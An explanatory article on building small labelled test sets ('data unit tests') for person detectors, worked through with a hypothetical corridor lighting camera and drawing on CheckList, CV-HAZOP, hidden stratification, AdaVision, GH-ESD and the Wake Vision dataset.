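# Unit-style tests for detectors: building small labelled test sets and judging what a pass shows

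## What a unit test for a detector is and what it is said to show

A detector is a learned model that reports whether and where a kind of object, such as a person or a face, appears in an image. Because developers train it on labelled pictures instead of writing its rules by hand, they can learn very little from its code about how it will handle a man in a dark coat at the far end of a corridor. Many teams therefore keep small labelled sets of images, one for each situation they care about, and require every new version of the model to reach a fixed score on each set. A set and its rule for passing form a *data unit test*, and all the tests that a version must pass make up its *test suite*. The term "unit test" comes from programming, where developers have long checked small pieces of code one at a time.

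Sellers of detectors also offer the tests as a reason to trust the product. Plumerai, which makes compact person detectors, wrote in a blog post, *Great TinyML needs high-quality data* (2021), that its data unit tests "guarantee" reliable performance for its customers' use-cases. Whether a pass justifies so strong a claim depends on how the developer chose the images and where the customer puts the camera.

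A hypothetical firm fits cameras to the corridor ceilings of an office building. A person detector processes the images, and a controller dims the lights once the detector has found nobody for ten minutes. This use is realistic, since Texas Instruments' *PLMR-3P-PEODET*, a product listing for Plumerai's person detector, includes lighting control and occupancy detection among the target applications. The firm writes down the detector's *operating conditions*, the range of places, lighting, people and cameras it is meant to work with (called the operational design domain in standards). These conditions cover the corridors on four floors, by day and under night lighting, with adults standing, sitting or walking up to 15 metres from the camera. The test suite has four tests: people seen from behind, people beyond 7 metres, people partly hidden by a door frame or a trolley, and empty corridors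 with coats on hooks.

### Scoring a detector

For every image, the detector returns a list of boxes, rectangles around supposed people, each with a confidence score that usually runs from 0 to 1. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), a paper on generating images that make vision models fail, mentions detectors that produce thousands of candidate boxes per image before filtering. The user therefore picks a confidence threshold and discards the boxes below it. *TRACE* (2026), a study of agents that use a first-person camera to follow a person, kept person boxes that scored 0.30 or more, up to 20 per frame. The score resembles a probability, but Kästner (2025) warns in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production* that most models are uncalibrated, so boxes with a score of 0.8 need not be right eight times in ten.

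To decide whether a detector's box is correct, developers usually compare it with the box a human annotator drew around the same person, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels further right. They share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. Developers commonly accept 0.5 or more as a match. If the detector's box were another 10 pixels to the right, the overlap would drop to a third and the box would count as two errors, a missed person and a box with nobody in it. Each label can match only one box, so a second box on the same person also counts against the detector. This strictness is a little odd for a light switch, because switching the light depends on whether somebody is there, not on the person's outline.

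The measures are simple ratios. The *miss rate* is the share of real people that the detector fails to report, and *recall* is one minus the miss rate. A *false alarm* is a report of a person where there is none, and *precision* is the share of reports that are right. Suppose the firm's test for people seen from behind holds 50 images showing 60 people, and the firm tries two confidence thresholds:

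| Confidence threshold | Boxes kept | People found | People missed | False alarms | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57 | 54 | 6 | 3 | 6/60 = 10% | 54/57 = 95% |
| 0.3 | 68 | 57 | 3 | 11 | 3/60 = 5% | 57/68 = 84% |

A *pass rule* is a limit on a stated measure that the detector must meet. If the rule here is a miss rate of at most 5 percent, the detector fails at a threshold of 0.5 and passes at 0.3. But the lower threshold also flags more coats. If the empty-corridor test allows 5 false alarms in 100 images, and the detector raises 2 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.3, it passes one test at each threshold but never both. The product runs at a single threshold, so a pass is only meaningful for the detector at the threshold the firm will ship.

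Precision needs particular care because it depends on how many people the images contain. In the row for 0.5, the detector raises 3 false alarms in 50 images. If it raised them at the same rate in an ordinary corridor at night, where one frame in a hundred shows one person, then in 10,000 frames it would find 90 of the 100 people and raise 600 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 95 percent to 13 percent, even though the detector had not changed. Accuracy is an even worse guide. Kästner gives the example of a cancer screening in which one patient in 2,000 is ill. A model that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9 percent of the time but misses every patient who has cancer.

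### How the tests differ from software unit tests

*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) describes the classical software unit test as three steps: arrange, act and assert. The programmer sets up the inputs, calls the code, and checks the result against the expected one. A failed check means the code contains a logical error. One of Kästner's running examples is a function that returns the day after a given date. A programmer might call it with 28 February 2024 and expect 29 February, and would not accept a function that got only 99 percent of dates right.

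Such a tiny test is informative for two reasons. The calendar is a specification that determines the right answer for every input, and the programmer has reason to treat many inputs alike. A function that handles the 3rd of the month will almost certainly handle the 15th, because the same lines of code deal with both, so a sensible tester concentrates on leap years and the 28th to the 31st. Even then, Kästner notes, testing gives some confidence in the code but no guarantee.

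A detector lacks both supports. No document specifies, for every possible image, whether it shows a person. Product documentation settles some cases. Plumerai's *People/Vehicle/Animal/Package Detection* counts people in reflections and on screens as people, excludes cartoons and paintings, and excludes people inside closed vehicles when they are "not clearly visible", a phrase that two annotators could easily interpret differently. Under that definition, a detector is correct to report a person when it sees a reflection in a glass corridor door. This does no harm if the detector controls the lighting, but it would make a head count wrong.

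Success on one image doesn't guarantee success on the next. A detector that finds a woman from behind in a red jumper may miss her in a grey one against a grey wall, and no line of code separates the two cases. Developers therefore don't treat any single example as decisive. Kästner would not reject a model for one wrong prediction and advises against the term model "bug". Instead, developers measure how often the detector is right over many images, using the labels in place of a specification. How many images they need is a statistical question. Kästner still regards tests of specific behaviours as a form of unit testing, with each behaviour serving as a partial specification of what the model should have learned.

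Plumerai also ships the older kind of test. The *Unittests* page of its technical documentation describes a folder with 18 photographs of one person's face and a text file of numbers. The face identification software should turn the photographs into those same numbers, with a small deviation allowed if the customer uses a different program to decode the images. This test catches a faulty installation, but it would pass even if the numbers were useless for telling one face from another.

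### Where the practice came from

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, gave an early public account of such tests in a talk at the ScaledML conference in February 2020. One of his cases was a stop sign half hidden by leaves. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a news item on the talk, reports that engineers noticed the boxes around such signs flickering. They trained a rough detector for hidden signs, sent it to customers' cars, and got back tens of thousands of examples.

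In *How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production*, the blogger phucnsp (2020) describes how the team uses unit tests. For a new kind of object, the team labels a first set of images, writes a first set of unit tests, and trains the model. While the tests fail, the team has the cars collect more images of the failing situations, labels them, retrains the model and enlarges the tests. The stop-sign tests cover heavy rain or snow, heavy occlusion and tilted signs, and the team tracks each separately because a single average would hide which kind the model still gets wrong. phucnsp reports that accuracy rose from about 40 to 99 percent over repeated rounds, but gives only round figures and doesn't state the number of images. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* summarises Karpathy's talk from the following year, by which time the team was making new unit tests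 from wrong predictions observed in the cars and had repeated the cycle seven times for one release.

Anyone borrowing Tesla's tests should know that the images came from the same kind of cars that would run the detector, so the tests came from the environment they were supposed to represent. Passing the tests was also not enough to release a feature. In phucnsp's outline, a quality team still has to sign off, the new detector may run for a time in "shadow mode", where its output does not affect the driving, and the team evaluates the feature on data from the cars before shipping it.

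In the same spring, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to language models in *Beyond Accuracy*, under the name CheckList. They distinguished three types of test. A *minimum functionality test*, modelled on the software unit test, is a set of simple labelled examples that target one behaviour. An *invariance test* changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, and a *directional expectation test* changes it in a way that should move the output in a known direction. For the corridor camera, the firm could brighten an image slightly and expect the same boxes, or paint one person out and expect the number of reported people not to rise. Invariance and directional tests don't need labels, so they are easy to run in large numbers. They are also easier to pass than they look, because a detector that misses the person both before and after the brightening passes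 the invariance test.

These tests are appealing because they can reveal faults that benchmark scores hide. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and the models scored 92.7 and 94.8 percent on a standard benchmark. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8 percent of the time and RoBERTa 7.2 percent. Commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on 90 percent or more. In a user study, practitioners who worked with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who worked without it. These results are strong evidence that the tests help find faults, but they don't show whether a model that passes will work well for its users, which is what matters to the buyer of a detector.

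In a blog post on CheckList, the data scientist Jeremy Jordan used "minimum functionality test" and "data unit test" interchangeably. He wanted teams to run such tests alongside the ordinary evaluation, because a new version can improve the overall score and get worse on a critical subset. Plumerai applied the idea to people in camera images in a 2021 post. Every model the company ships has to exceed an accuracy threshold on chosen subsets of its data, including people standing far away, people seen only from behind, and scenes with coats and other fabrics that might confuse the model. Plumerai collects images from its products' cameras, since public photographs can teach a model misleading shortcuts. It also published a failed test, which illustrates the most dependable use of data unit tests, finding where a model should not be used. The test covered people in a hallway beyond 7 metres,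 and the company concluded from the result that it could not yet rely on the model at large distances.

Developers still use tests of this kind. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) builds on CheckList to test large language models. MathWorks' *Automate Testing for Vision Vehicle Detector* runs a vehicle detector through named simulated scenes, each tied to a written test requirement. In one scene, the car ahead pulls out to overtake on a curve. *Common Sense*, updated in May 2026 by Kognic, a company that labels data for self-driving vehicles, describes a stricter test than a pass rate over many images. Annotators mark the regions of a scene that the system has to get right. At a crossing, the system must find the pedestrian on the left and the vehicles driving across, and it must report the clear road ahead as empty, since a false alarm there could trigger emergency braking.

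Kognic presents this kind of test as a way to establish when a vehicle should *not* go on the road. In Kognic's *Pre-Production Validation Challenges in Autonomy Systems*, updated in October 2026, the same kind of test has become a "release criterion". These uses differ because missing a plainly visible pedestrian at a crossing is enough to disqualify a system, whatever else it can do, while finding the pedestrian shows only that the system has met a minimum.

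### Four inferences from a pass to a reliable system

Plumerai's claims for its tests have varied in a similar way. In a 2021 post, the company promised reliable performance in customers' use cases. Its current documentation still uses the word "guarantee" but applies it to "specific subsets of our dataset". The Texas Instruments listing, whose latest software release dates from November 2025, describes the tests as "warranting robust performance on diverse people and settings". The narrowest claim is close to true by definition, because a detector that passed on certain images works on those images at the rate the pass rule requires. To accept the widest claim, a customer has to accept four further steps.

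The first step goes from the test images to the *slice*, which is all possible images that share the stated property, such as every image of a person seen from behind in these corridors. Finding 57 of 60 people supports a statement about the slice only if the 60 are roughly a fair sample of it. Sixty strangers filmed on sixty different days might be, but six colleagues whom the firm filmed ten times each on one afternoon are not, even though the detection rate is the same.

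The firm then has to infer from its four slices how the detector will perform across all its operating conditions, which include situations that no test covers and combinations that the tests barely cover. Suppose 5 percent of the people in the test for views from behind are also more than 7 metres away. The detector could miss 40 percent of those distant people and still have a miss rate of 4 percent on the whole test if it missed only about 2 percent of the others.

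A third inference is that the result will hold in another environment. Kästner points out that ordinary evaluation measures performance on new data from the same source as the old. A cancer model may do much worse in a different hospital, with other equipment and other patients. If the firm sells its corridor system to a hospital, the images will include beds, wheelchairs, gowns and polished floors. Such a difference between the images used to test a detector and those it processes in use is called a *distribution shift*. Collecting another thousand images in the office would not reveal its effect.

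The last step goes from the detector to the whole system, which here is the camera, the detector and the controller that dims the lights after ten minutes. The same miss rate can have different effects on this system. For example, ten people might each be alone in a different corridor with its own camera, controller and lights, while the detector has a miss rate of 10 percent. If it misses each person in one frame out of ten, scattered at random, the lights stay on because it finds the person again in the next frame. If it finds nine of them in every frame but never finds the tenth, who is sitting still at the far end of a corridor, that person ends up in the dark.

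## Choosing the conditions to test

None of the corridor firm's four tests would reveal that the detector misses a person sitting still at the far end, leaving them in the dark. The firm tests people beyond 7 metres, but everyone in those images might be walking. It could discover the gap by working out what the lighting system requires of the detector, by studying complaints, or by searching a large stock of images for ones the detector gets wrong. These methods find different conditions, so the firm needs more than one.

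### Requirements and hazards

In *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, Gauerhof derives requirements for a pedestrian detector from two hazards: braking too late or not at all, and braking for no reason. The requirements are templates, with numbers to be filled in from the driving task. The detector must find pedestrians of a certain height and width in pixels, even with a certain percentage of the body concealed, and must stay below a set number of misses and false alarms per 1,000 frames. Speed and braking distance determine how far ahead the car must find a person, and that distance determines how large the person appears in the image.

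The lighting system has two similar hazards, which are that the lights dim while someone is present or stay bright when no one is. Suppose a person 1.7 metres tall appears 94 pixels tall at 7.5 metres. At 15 metres, the limit of the operating conditions, the same person appears about 47 pixels tall, and a seated person whose head is 1.3 metres above the floor appears about 36 pixels tall. Seated people at the far end are therefore among the smallest the detector has to find. They also stay in one place, so if the detector misses them once, it may well miss them for ten minutes. This justifies adding a test for them before anyone complains.

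This kind of reasoning only works for conditions that somebody thinks of. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues made the search for conditions more systematic in *CV-HAZOP* by borrowing Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), a procedure safety engineers use on complex systems. The engineers split a system into parts, list each part's properties, and combine every property with a fixed set of *guide words* such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of". For each combination, experts work out what that deviation would mean and what harm it could do.

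Zendel and colleagues applied this to a general vision system. They followed the light from its source, through the air, to the objects in the scene, into the lens and sensor, and on to the algorithm, and counted anything that loses information along the way as a hazard. Combining 52 properties with 17 guide words took them a year of work and discussion and produced a public checklist of 947 entries. The table pairs simplified versions of five entries with cases from the corridor.

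| Part | Property and guide word | Consequence on the checklist | Possible case in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity, "more" | Overexposed objects | Low sun through the end window |
| Object | Texture, "no" | The object looks uniform | A plain grey coat against a grey wall |
| Several objects | Reflectance, "close" | A mirrored scene passes for a real one | A glass door reflects the corridor |
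| Lens | Aperture, "where else" | A reflection inside the lens looks like an object | A bright lamp leaves a pale shape on an empty floor |
| Sensor | Exposure, "less" | Underexposure hides detail | Dark clothes under night lighting |

A user of the checklist first strikes out the hazards that can't occur in the application. Six experts did this for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras, and kept 289 hazards. They then looked for these hazards in three popular datasets that researchers had been using to rank algorithms. Two sets of indoor scenes contained 34 and 57 of them. KITTI, a set of street scenes, contained the most, with 76, but even KITTI lacked about three-quarters of the relevant hazards.

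All six stereo algorithms made more errors in the image regions that the experts had marked as hazardous than over the whole image, by factors of 1.05 to 2.23. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017) confirmed with nine algorithms that frames with hazards tend to be difficult, and found that even small subsets of challenging data allow a meaningful evaluation. That is encouraging for small tests, although neither study used a person detector.

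The checklist covers optics well. One entry in *Our Annotaed Verison of CV HAZOP Checklist* describes how a light source in an unexpected position can lower the detection rate of an algorithm trained on older scenes. This could happen if an electrician replaced ceiling lamps with wall lamps. But the firm can't learn from a generic entry about an object's position that people in this building sit on the floor to take phone calls.

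An entry like "less exposure" also doesn't specify how dark the test images should be. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set this kind of limit by measuring what people can tolerate. They used CV-HAZOP to choose eight changes to an image, including frost, blur and brightness. They then showed about 2,000 people pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each one showed a car. They scored each altered picture from 0 to 1 for how much visible quality it had lost, and for each kind of change they found the score at which people became significantly less accurate than on the original pictures. It was 0.84 for frost but only 0.48 for random shifts in colour. They require a model to be at least as accurate on pictures altered up to that limit as it is on the originals.

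None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. The shortfalls in accuracy ranged from about half a percentage point or less on ordinary photographs to as much as 8 points on a dataset of very low-resolution pictures. The researchers left object detection to future work, so the corridor firm would have to repeat the experiment with people in its own images. It may also want a stricter limit than human vision, because someone standing in a dimmed corridor needs the light whether or not an annotator could spot them in the frame.

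### Failures in use

Developers discover some conditions only after people start using the system. Tesla drew many of its tests from errors in customers' cars, and Zendel and colleagues intended to update their checklist with lessons from systems in operation. Suppose a technician complains that the lights dimmed while she was kneeling at a floor socket. The firm's written operating conditions include adults standing, sitting and walking, so kneeling is missing from both the conditions and the tests. The firm can add it to both, or tell customers that the detector doesn't cover it.

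It is often unclear which condition a single failure belongs to. Gauerhof cites a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot misclassified a crossing truck with a white tarpaulin. A tester could file this failure under white vehicles, crossing vehicles or large plain surfaces, and would collect different images in each case.

Gauerhof's own method is to look for recurring errors, which are also the ones that leave somebody in the dark in the corridor. She ran a pedestrian detector on driving video, pulled out the sequences in which it missed a person or reported a "ghost", and checked whether those sequences had features in common. Because neighbouring frames differ little, an error that recurs through a sequence points to a systematic weakness. She identified ten categories of error this way.

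Complaints are a biased record, however, because people left in the dark will contact the firm, but hardly anybody will report that a coat kept the lights on all night. To find those errors, the firm would have to check its logs for corridors that never dim. Where a miss can kill, waiting for failures is indefensible as the only method. Another of Gauerhof's examples is the pedestrian an Uber car ran over in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle.

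### Searching for hidden failures

Ordinary test results may already contain evidence of a failure that the developer hasn't noticed. A category such as "fracture" contains subgroups that nobody has labelled, and a good average can conceal poor results on some of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One model found 98.1 percent of hip fractures overall but only 90.0 percent of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 cases.

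Their most worrying example concerns collapsed lungs. A radiologist reviewed the cases a model had missed and noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test images for drains and measured how well the model ranked ill patients above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four in five of the cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already being treated, while the untreated ones were in the most danger. According to *Wake Vision* (2024), overall accuracy can also overestimate the real performance of person detectors, because images from the internet contain too few difficult settings such as low light.

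One remedy is to split the results by what the developer has recorded, such as the floor, the camera and the time of day. However, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that important failures in medical images do not always correspond to the available information. In the hospital study, nobody had recorded drains until the radiologist saw the pattern.

A computer can help by grouping images that have similar features in the model and comparing the groups' error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the lung images, drains appeared in 84 percent of a group with few errors and 17 percent of a group with many, a difference that a person could easily have spotted. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method separated almost nothing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such grouping can fail because developers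 train models to ignore irrelevant variation, so the features used for grouping may lack the variation that causes the errors. Grouping might miss a slightly unfocused corridor camera for that reason.

Domino, an automatic tool for image classifiers, groups images by the classifier's errors and by their position in CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in one numerical space so that a sentence lies close to the pictures it describes. Domino then writes a caption for each group, which is a guess about what the failures have in common. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, give the example "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". The caption describes a coherent group, but when they collected more pictures that matched it, the classifier failed on only 10 percent.

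Gao and colleagues built AdaVision, which has a person check each guess against new images while the search is under way. A search for failures on stop signs runs as follows:

1. The user types "stop sign", and the tool retrieves the closest matches from LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion images with text.
2. The tool runs the model on them, and the user marks a small number of results as pass, fail or off-topic.
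3. The tool blends the text query with up to three of the marked images, preferring failures, and retrieves more images that resemble the blend. A quick classifier trained on the user's marks puts the likely failures first.
4. The user marks the new results, renames the topic if a pattern emerges (for example "stop sign in snow"), and searches again.
5. Once a topic is exhausted, the language model GPT-3 proposes others, based on earlier topics with high failure rates and on prompts about what might make a stop sign hard to see.

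Forty people with graduate-level training in the field tried AdaVision, 16 of them on object detection. Each had one round of 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and one with a plain text search. They found close to twice as many failures with AdaVision, and 12 of the 40 found at least two distinct failing groups with it, compared with one person using the plain search. One discovery was that Google's Cloud Vision detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

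In a separate experiment on image classifiers, Gao and colleagues tested 30 AdaVision topics and 30 from each of two versions of Domino on fresh images, and reported that AdaVision's failure rates were two to three times Domino's. The larger classifier failed on 28.5 percent of the images in AdaVision's topics, against 8.6 and 7.3 percent in Domino's. The smaller one failed on 56.9 percent, against 20.4 and 25.5 percent. They left out Domino's nonsensical captions, such as "a photo of setup by banana", which favoured Domino, but they had also picked the AdaVision topics with the most failures.

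They also showed that a developer can fix the failures the search finds. After further training on 600 images from the 30 topics, the larger classifier's accuracy on held-out images of those topics rose from 72.6 to 91.2 percent, while its accuracy on the standard ImageNet benchmark stayed at 88.4 percent. But training on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects instead raised the held-out accuracy to 82.5 percent, so about half of the gain did not depend on finding the failures. Fixing a detector takes more work, because a "fail" label doesn't show where the missed object is, and someone has to draw the boxes before training.

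Few of LAION's pictures will resemble the view from a corridor ceiling, but the tool can search any large unlabelled collection, including the firm's own footage. Suppose the firm does this and finds that the detector often misses people carrying large boxes. The retrieved images show that the problem exists, but every round steered the search towards failures, so the firm needs new images of people with boxes to measure how common the problem is.

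Detectors also pose a difficulty that classifiers don't, because a detector can find nine people in an image and miss the tenth. *GH-ESD*, a December 2025 paper from Apple by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, therefore examines each object and each false alarm separately. A language model lists hypotheses about which situations are likely to cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, describes regions in a sample of the data, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis. The method keeps a hypothesis only if the detector's errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

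To evaluate GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues ran four detectors on more than 12,000 images, and three experts defined 21 kinds of failure among the errors. On average, 73 percent of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for each kind belonged to that kind, compared with 63 percent for HiBug2, an earlier method that combines descriptive tags. GH-ESD was better at finding missed objects (79 percent) than false alarms (64 percent). These figures are probably too high for all the methods, because the team removed every error outside the 21 kinds from the benchmark, and the errors a developer faces are messier. The team also retrained a detector with extra weight on images of bicycles partly hidden by people. Its average precision for bicycles, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining.

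The firm shouldn't delete a test merely because a search failed to confirm the hypothesis behind it. Two of the rejected hypotheses concerned very distant cars, where errors followed no consistent trend, and cars heavily hidden by trees, which were too rare to judge. Neither result means that a detector handles such cars well. The vision-language model can also be wrong about which objects fit a condition. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, note that such models often misjudge counting, spatial relations and viewpoint. "Seen from behind" depends on viewpoint and "behind a trolley" on a spatial relation, so a person should check the matches.

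The results for GH-ESD also suggest starting with requirements and known hazards, then using searches and complaints to extend the list. Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge scored 62 percent on their own, those from the data only 21 percent, and the two together 73 percent. A search can't reveal failures in situations that are absent from the images, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If nobody in the firm's footage uses crutches, the search can't show whether the detector fails on people who do.

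### Tests of absence

Most of these methods test for people the detector misses. A detector that reported a person in every part of every image would pass all of those tests, so the suite also needs *tests of absence*, which use images where the detector should report nothing. Kognic's clear road ahead and Plumerai's coats and fabrics are examples. Tests of absence are not enough on their own either, because a broken detector that never reports anyone would pass them all.

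The most useful images contain things that resemble people. Dataset Ninja's *Pedestrian Detection Dataset* describes a 2020 collection with labels for 1,626 people and 1,368 person-like objects. Its creators included the person-like objects because a model trained only on people can't distinguish them from similar objects. AUT's *Object Detection* page offers 200 photographs from Florence, full of statues and mannequins, for testing head detectors. One of the 21 failures in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is an artistic face that a detector mistakes for a real one.

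Testing a detector on posters first requires deciding whether a picture of a person counts as a person. Plumerai's definition leaves this unclear for a life-size photograph of an employee on the wall. For the lighting system, the photograph shouldn't count, because a detector that reports it in every frame will keep the lights on permanently, even when nobody is there.

An empty corridor is worth testing too. Plumerai found that most dark photographs in the public Open Images dataset come from concerts and contain people. A tiny model trained on them can learn to associate darkness with people, and it will look accurate as long as the test photographs come from the same source. It might then report people in an empty office corridor at night.

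### Twelve tests for the corridor camera

The firm keeps its four original tests and adds eight. It records skin colour, gender and age where it can, instead of creating separate tests for them, so that it can compare miss rates between groups within each test. Gauerhof makes the same point about labelling such attributes in validation data. Each test covers one main condition, and combinations such as a seated person under night lighting need a separate method.

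| Test | Correct result | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| People seen from behind | Person | People walk away from the camera as often as towards it; Plumerai tests the same condition |
| People 7 to 15 metres away | Person | Within the operating conditions; Plumerai's own detector failed beyond 7 metres |
| People partly hidden by a door frame or trolley | Person | Gauerhof's requirement on concealment; guide word "part of" |
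| People sitting still at the far end | Person | Hazard: the lights dim on somebody; small in the image and missed repeatedly |
| People under night lighting | Person | Guide word "less" for exposure; difficult setting named in *Wake Vision* |
| People in front of a sunlit window | Person | Guide word "more" for light intensity |
| People in plain clothes the colour of the wall | Person | Guide word "no" for texture |
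| People kneeling or crouching | Person | The technician's complaint |
| People carrying large boxes | Person | Failures found by searching the firm's footage |
| Empty corridor with coats on hooks | Nothing | Hazard: the lights burn for nobody; Plumerai tests coats and fabrics |
| Empty corridor with posters and portraits | Nothing | Artistic faces in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark |
| Bare corridor, by day and at night | Nothing | Kognic's clear path; the link between darkness and people in public photographs |

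## Collecting and labelling the test images

The firm now has to find images for its twelve tests and decide what each image shows. It could use public collections, which are free and often labelled, or record its own images. If the test images come from the same unsuitable source as the training images, the tests can miss faults that the detector learned from that source.

### The source and the camera

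As Plumerai points out, people take most public photographs for pleasure, so concerts, food and art appear in them far more often than empty corridors. The dark concert pictures in Open Images show how this can make a test misleading. Suppose the firm fills its night-lighting test with 100 dark public photographs, 95 of them showing people. A detector that reports a person whenever the picture is dark will be right on those 95 and raise only 5 false alarms. In the corridor at three in the morning, it will report somebody in every frame, and the lights will never dim. A hundred night images of the empty corridor would expose this shortcut, but doubling the number of public photographs wouldn't, since most of the new dark ones would also come from concerts.

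Plumerai still trains on public photographs for their scale and variety, and looks for misleading links of this kind so it can correct them. A developer can tolerate some flaws in the training images if the test images are sound, because the test will reveal the resulting damage, but there is no similar safeguard against flawed test images.

The firm should therefore record its test images with the product's own camera, at the height where customers will mount it and with the same lens and image compression. A ceiling camera shows mostly the head and shoulders of anyone directly below it, a view that is rare in holiday photographs. If the firm saves only frames in which its current detector reports a person, the test will leave out most of the people the detector misses. Saving frames at random times avoids this but may capture almost nobody kneeling or carrying a large box, so the firm will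 have to stage those scenes, with different people on different days.

### Sorting the images into slices

*Wake Vision*, whose latest version appeared in April 2026, shows how much a developer can do with public photographs and automatic sorting. The dataset contains almost 6 million pictures from Open Images and is meant for tiny models that decide whether a person is in an image but don't draw a box around them. Its test set has 55,762 images, half of them with people.

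Its creators cut the test set into slices using simple proxies. They estimated distance from the share of the picture that the box around a person covers, counting more than 60 percent as near, 10 to 60 percent as medium, and less than 10 percent as far. They estimated lighting by converting each picture to grey and averaging its pixel values, which run from 0 for black to 255 for white. An average below 85 counts as dark and one above 170 as bright. The age and gender slices are based on how people looked to annotators.

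The table compares models trained on this dataset with models trained on Visual Wake Words, the smaller dataset it replaces. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. Each score is an average over three models.

| Slice | Test images | F1, trained on *Wake Vision* | F1, trained on Visual Wake Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived female | 2,157 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
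| Perceived male | 3,918 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Perceived young | 884 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Perceived middle-aged | 6,595 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Perceived older | 276 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Near | 16,333 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Far | at most 4,672 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Dark | 9,420 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Bright | 3,332 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Depictions of people | 978 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Other depictions | 1,101 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| No person and no depiction | 25,802 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

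Another 6,876 images show people at medium distance, and 43,010 have normal lighting. The slice for older people is so small that its score of 0.94 is much less certain than most of the others.

The newer models' overall accuracy of about 85 percent doesn't show how badly they do on distant people. They do worse there than the older models because the creators left out pictures in which the person covers less than 5 percent of the frame, whereas the limit in Visual Wake Words is 0.5 percent. The creators tried the lower limit, but it hurt performance in other settings. The slices also helped with design decisions. Enlarging the input image and enlarging the model had similar effects on overall accuracy, but image size mattered much more for distant people.

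"Far" in this dataset would still count as close in the corridor. If the firm's camera produces 640 by 480 pixel images, a person 7.5 metres away who appears 94 pixels tall and about 35 wide covers roughly 1 percent of the frame. That person would have to be within about 3.5 metres to cover 5 percent, so everyone in the firm's test for people beyond 7 metres would fall below the dataset's limit.

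Box area also depends on more than distance. A child, or an adult half hidden by a door frame, has a small box even at close range, and a telephoto lens gives a distant person a large one. Average brightness doesn't show where the light falls. If a sunlit window with pixel values around 250 fills a quarter of the picture and the rest is around 60, the average is about 108, so the picture counts as normally lit even though the person in front of the window is a black outline. The firm doesn't need these proxies for scenes it stages, because it can mark distances on the floor and note which lamps are on.

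*Wake Vision* also reports tests on pictures unlike those in the dataset: 2,570 taken from a vehicle, and two surveillance collections of 6,603 and 921 images with distant and overhead views. Models trained on the new dataset generally beat those trained on the old one, by margins that varied between collections. This is a reason to train on the new dataset, but it only compares two training sets, so the firm can't tell from it whether either model is good enough for a ceiling camera.

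### Labelling instructions

The labellers had to answer "person" if one was visible anywhere in the picture, and to mark paintings, sculptures, reflections and pictures of pictures as special cases. The creators' software counts a visible body part as a person by default. Their reasoning fits the corridor, where a light should stay on when only part of somebody is in the frame. They note that counting a foot may not make sense for a computer that wakes up when it detects someone. The right label depends on the product, so a firm that reuses somebody else's labels also adopts their definition of a person.

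The wording of the question also matters. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) compared ways of relabelling pedestrians in KITTI, a set of street scenes. In one version, eleven people answered whether the object in a box was a pedestrian. In another, eleven answered whether it was a real human and eleven answered what it was doing, because KITTI separates pedestrians from cyclists and seated people. The single question took 38 seconds of labour per box and the pair took 57. The single question introduced several hundred errors when its labels were compared with the team's most careful ones. The researchers concluded that poor relabelling can add more errors than it removes. "Should the light stay on?" would likewise be a bad question for the corridor because it combines what the picture shows with what the product should do.

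### Wrong labels and the pass rule

For *Wake Vision*, the researchers paid to have 70,898 of the validation and test images relabelled. Three people labelled each image, at 10 cents per image, for a total of $7,089.80. Relabelling the training images would have cost about $600,000, so the researchers spent the money on the validation and test images, where wrong labels would distort the reported scores. They then checked 500 random images themselves and estimated that 2.2 percent of the labels were still wrong, compared with 7.8 percent in Visual Wake Words.

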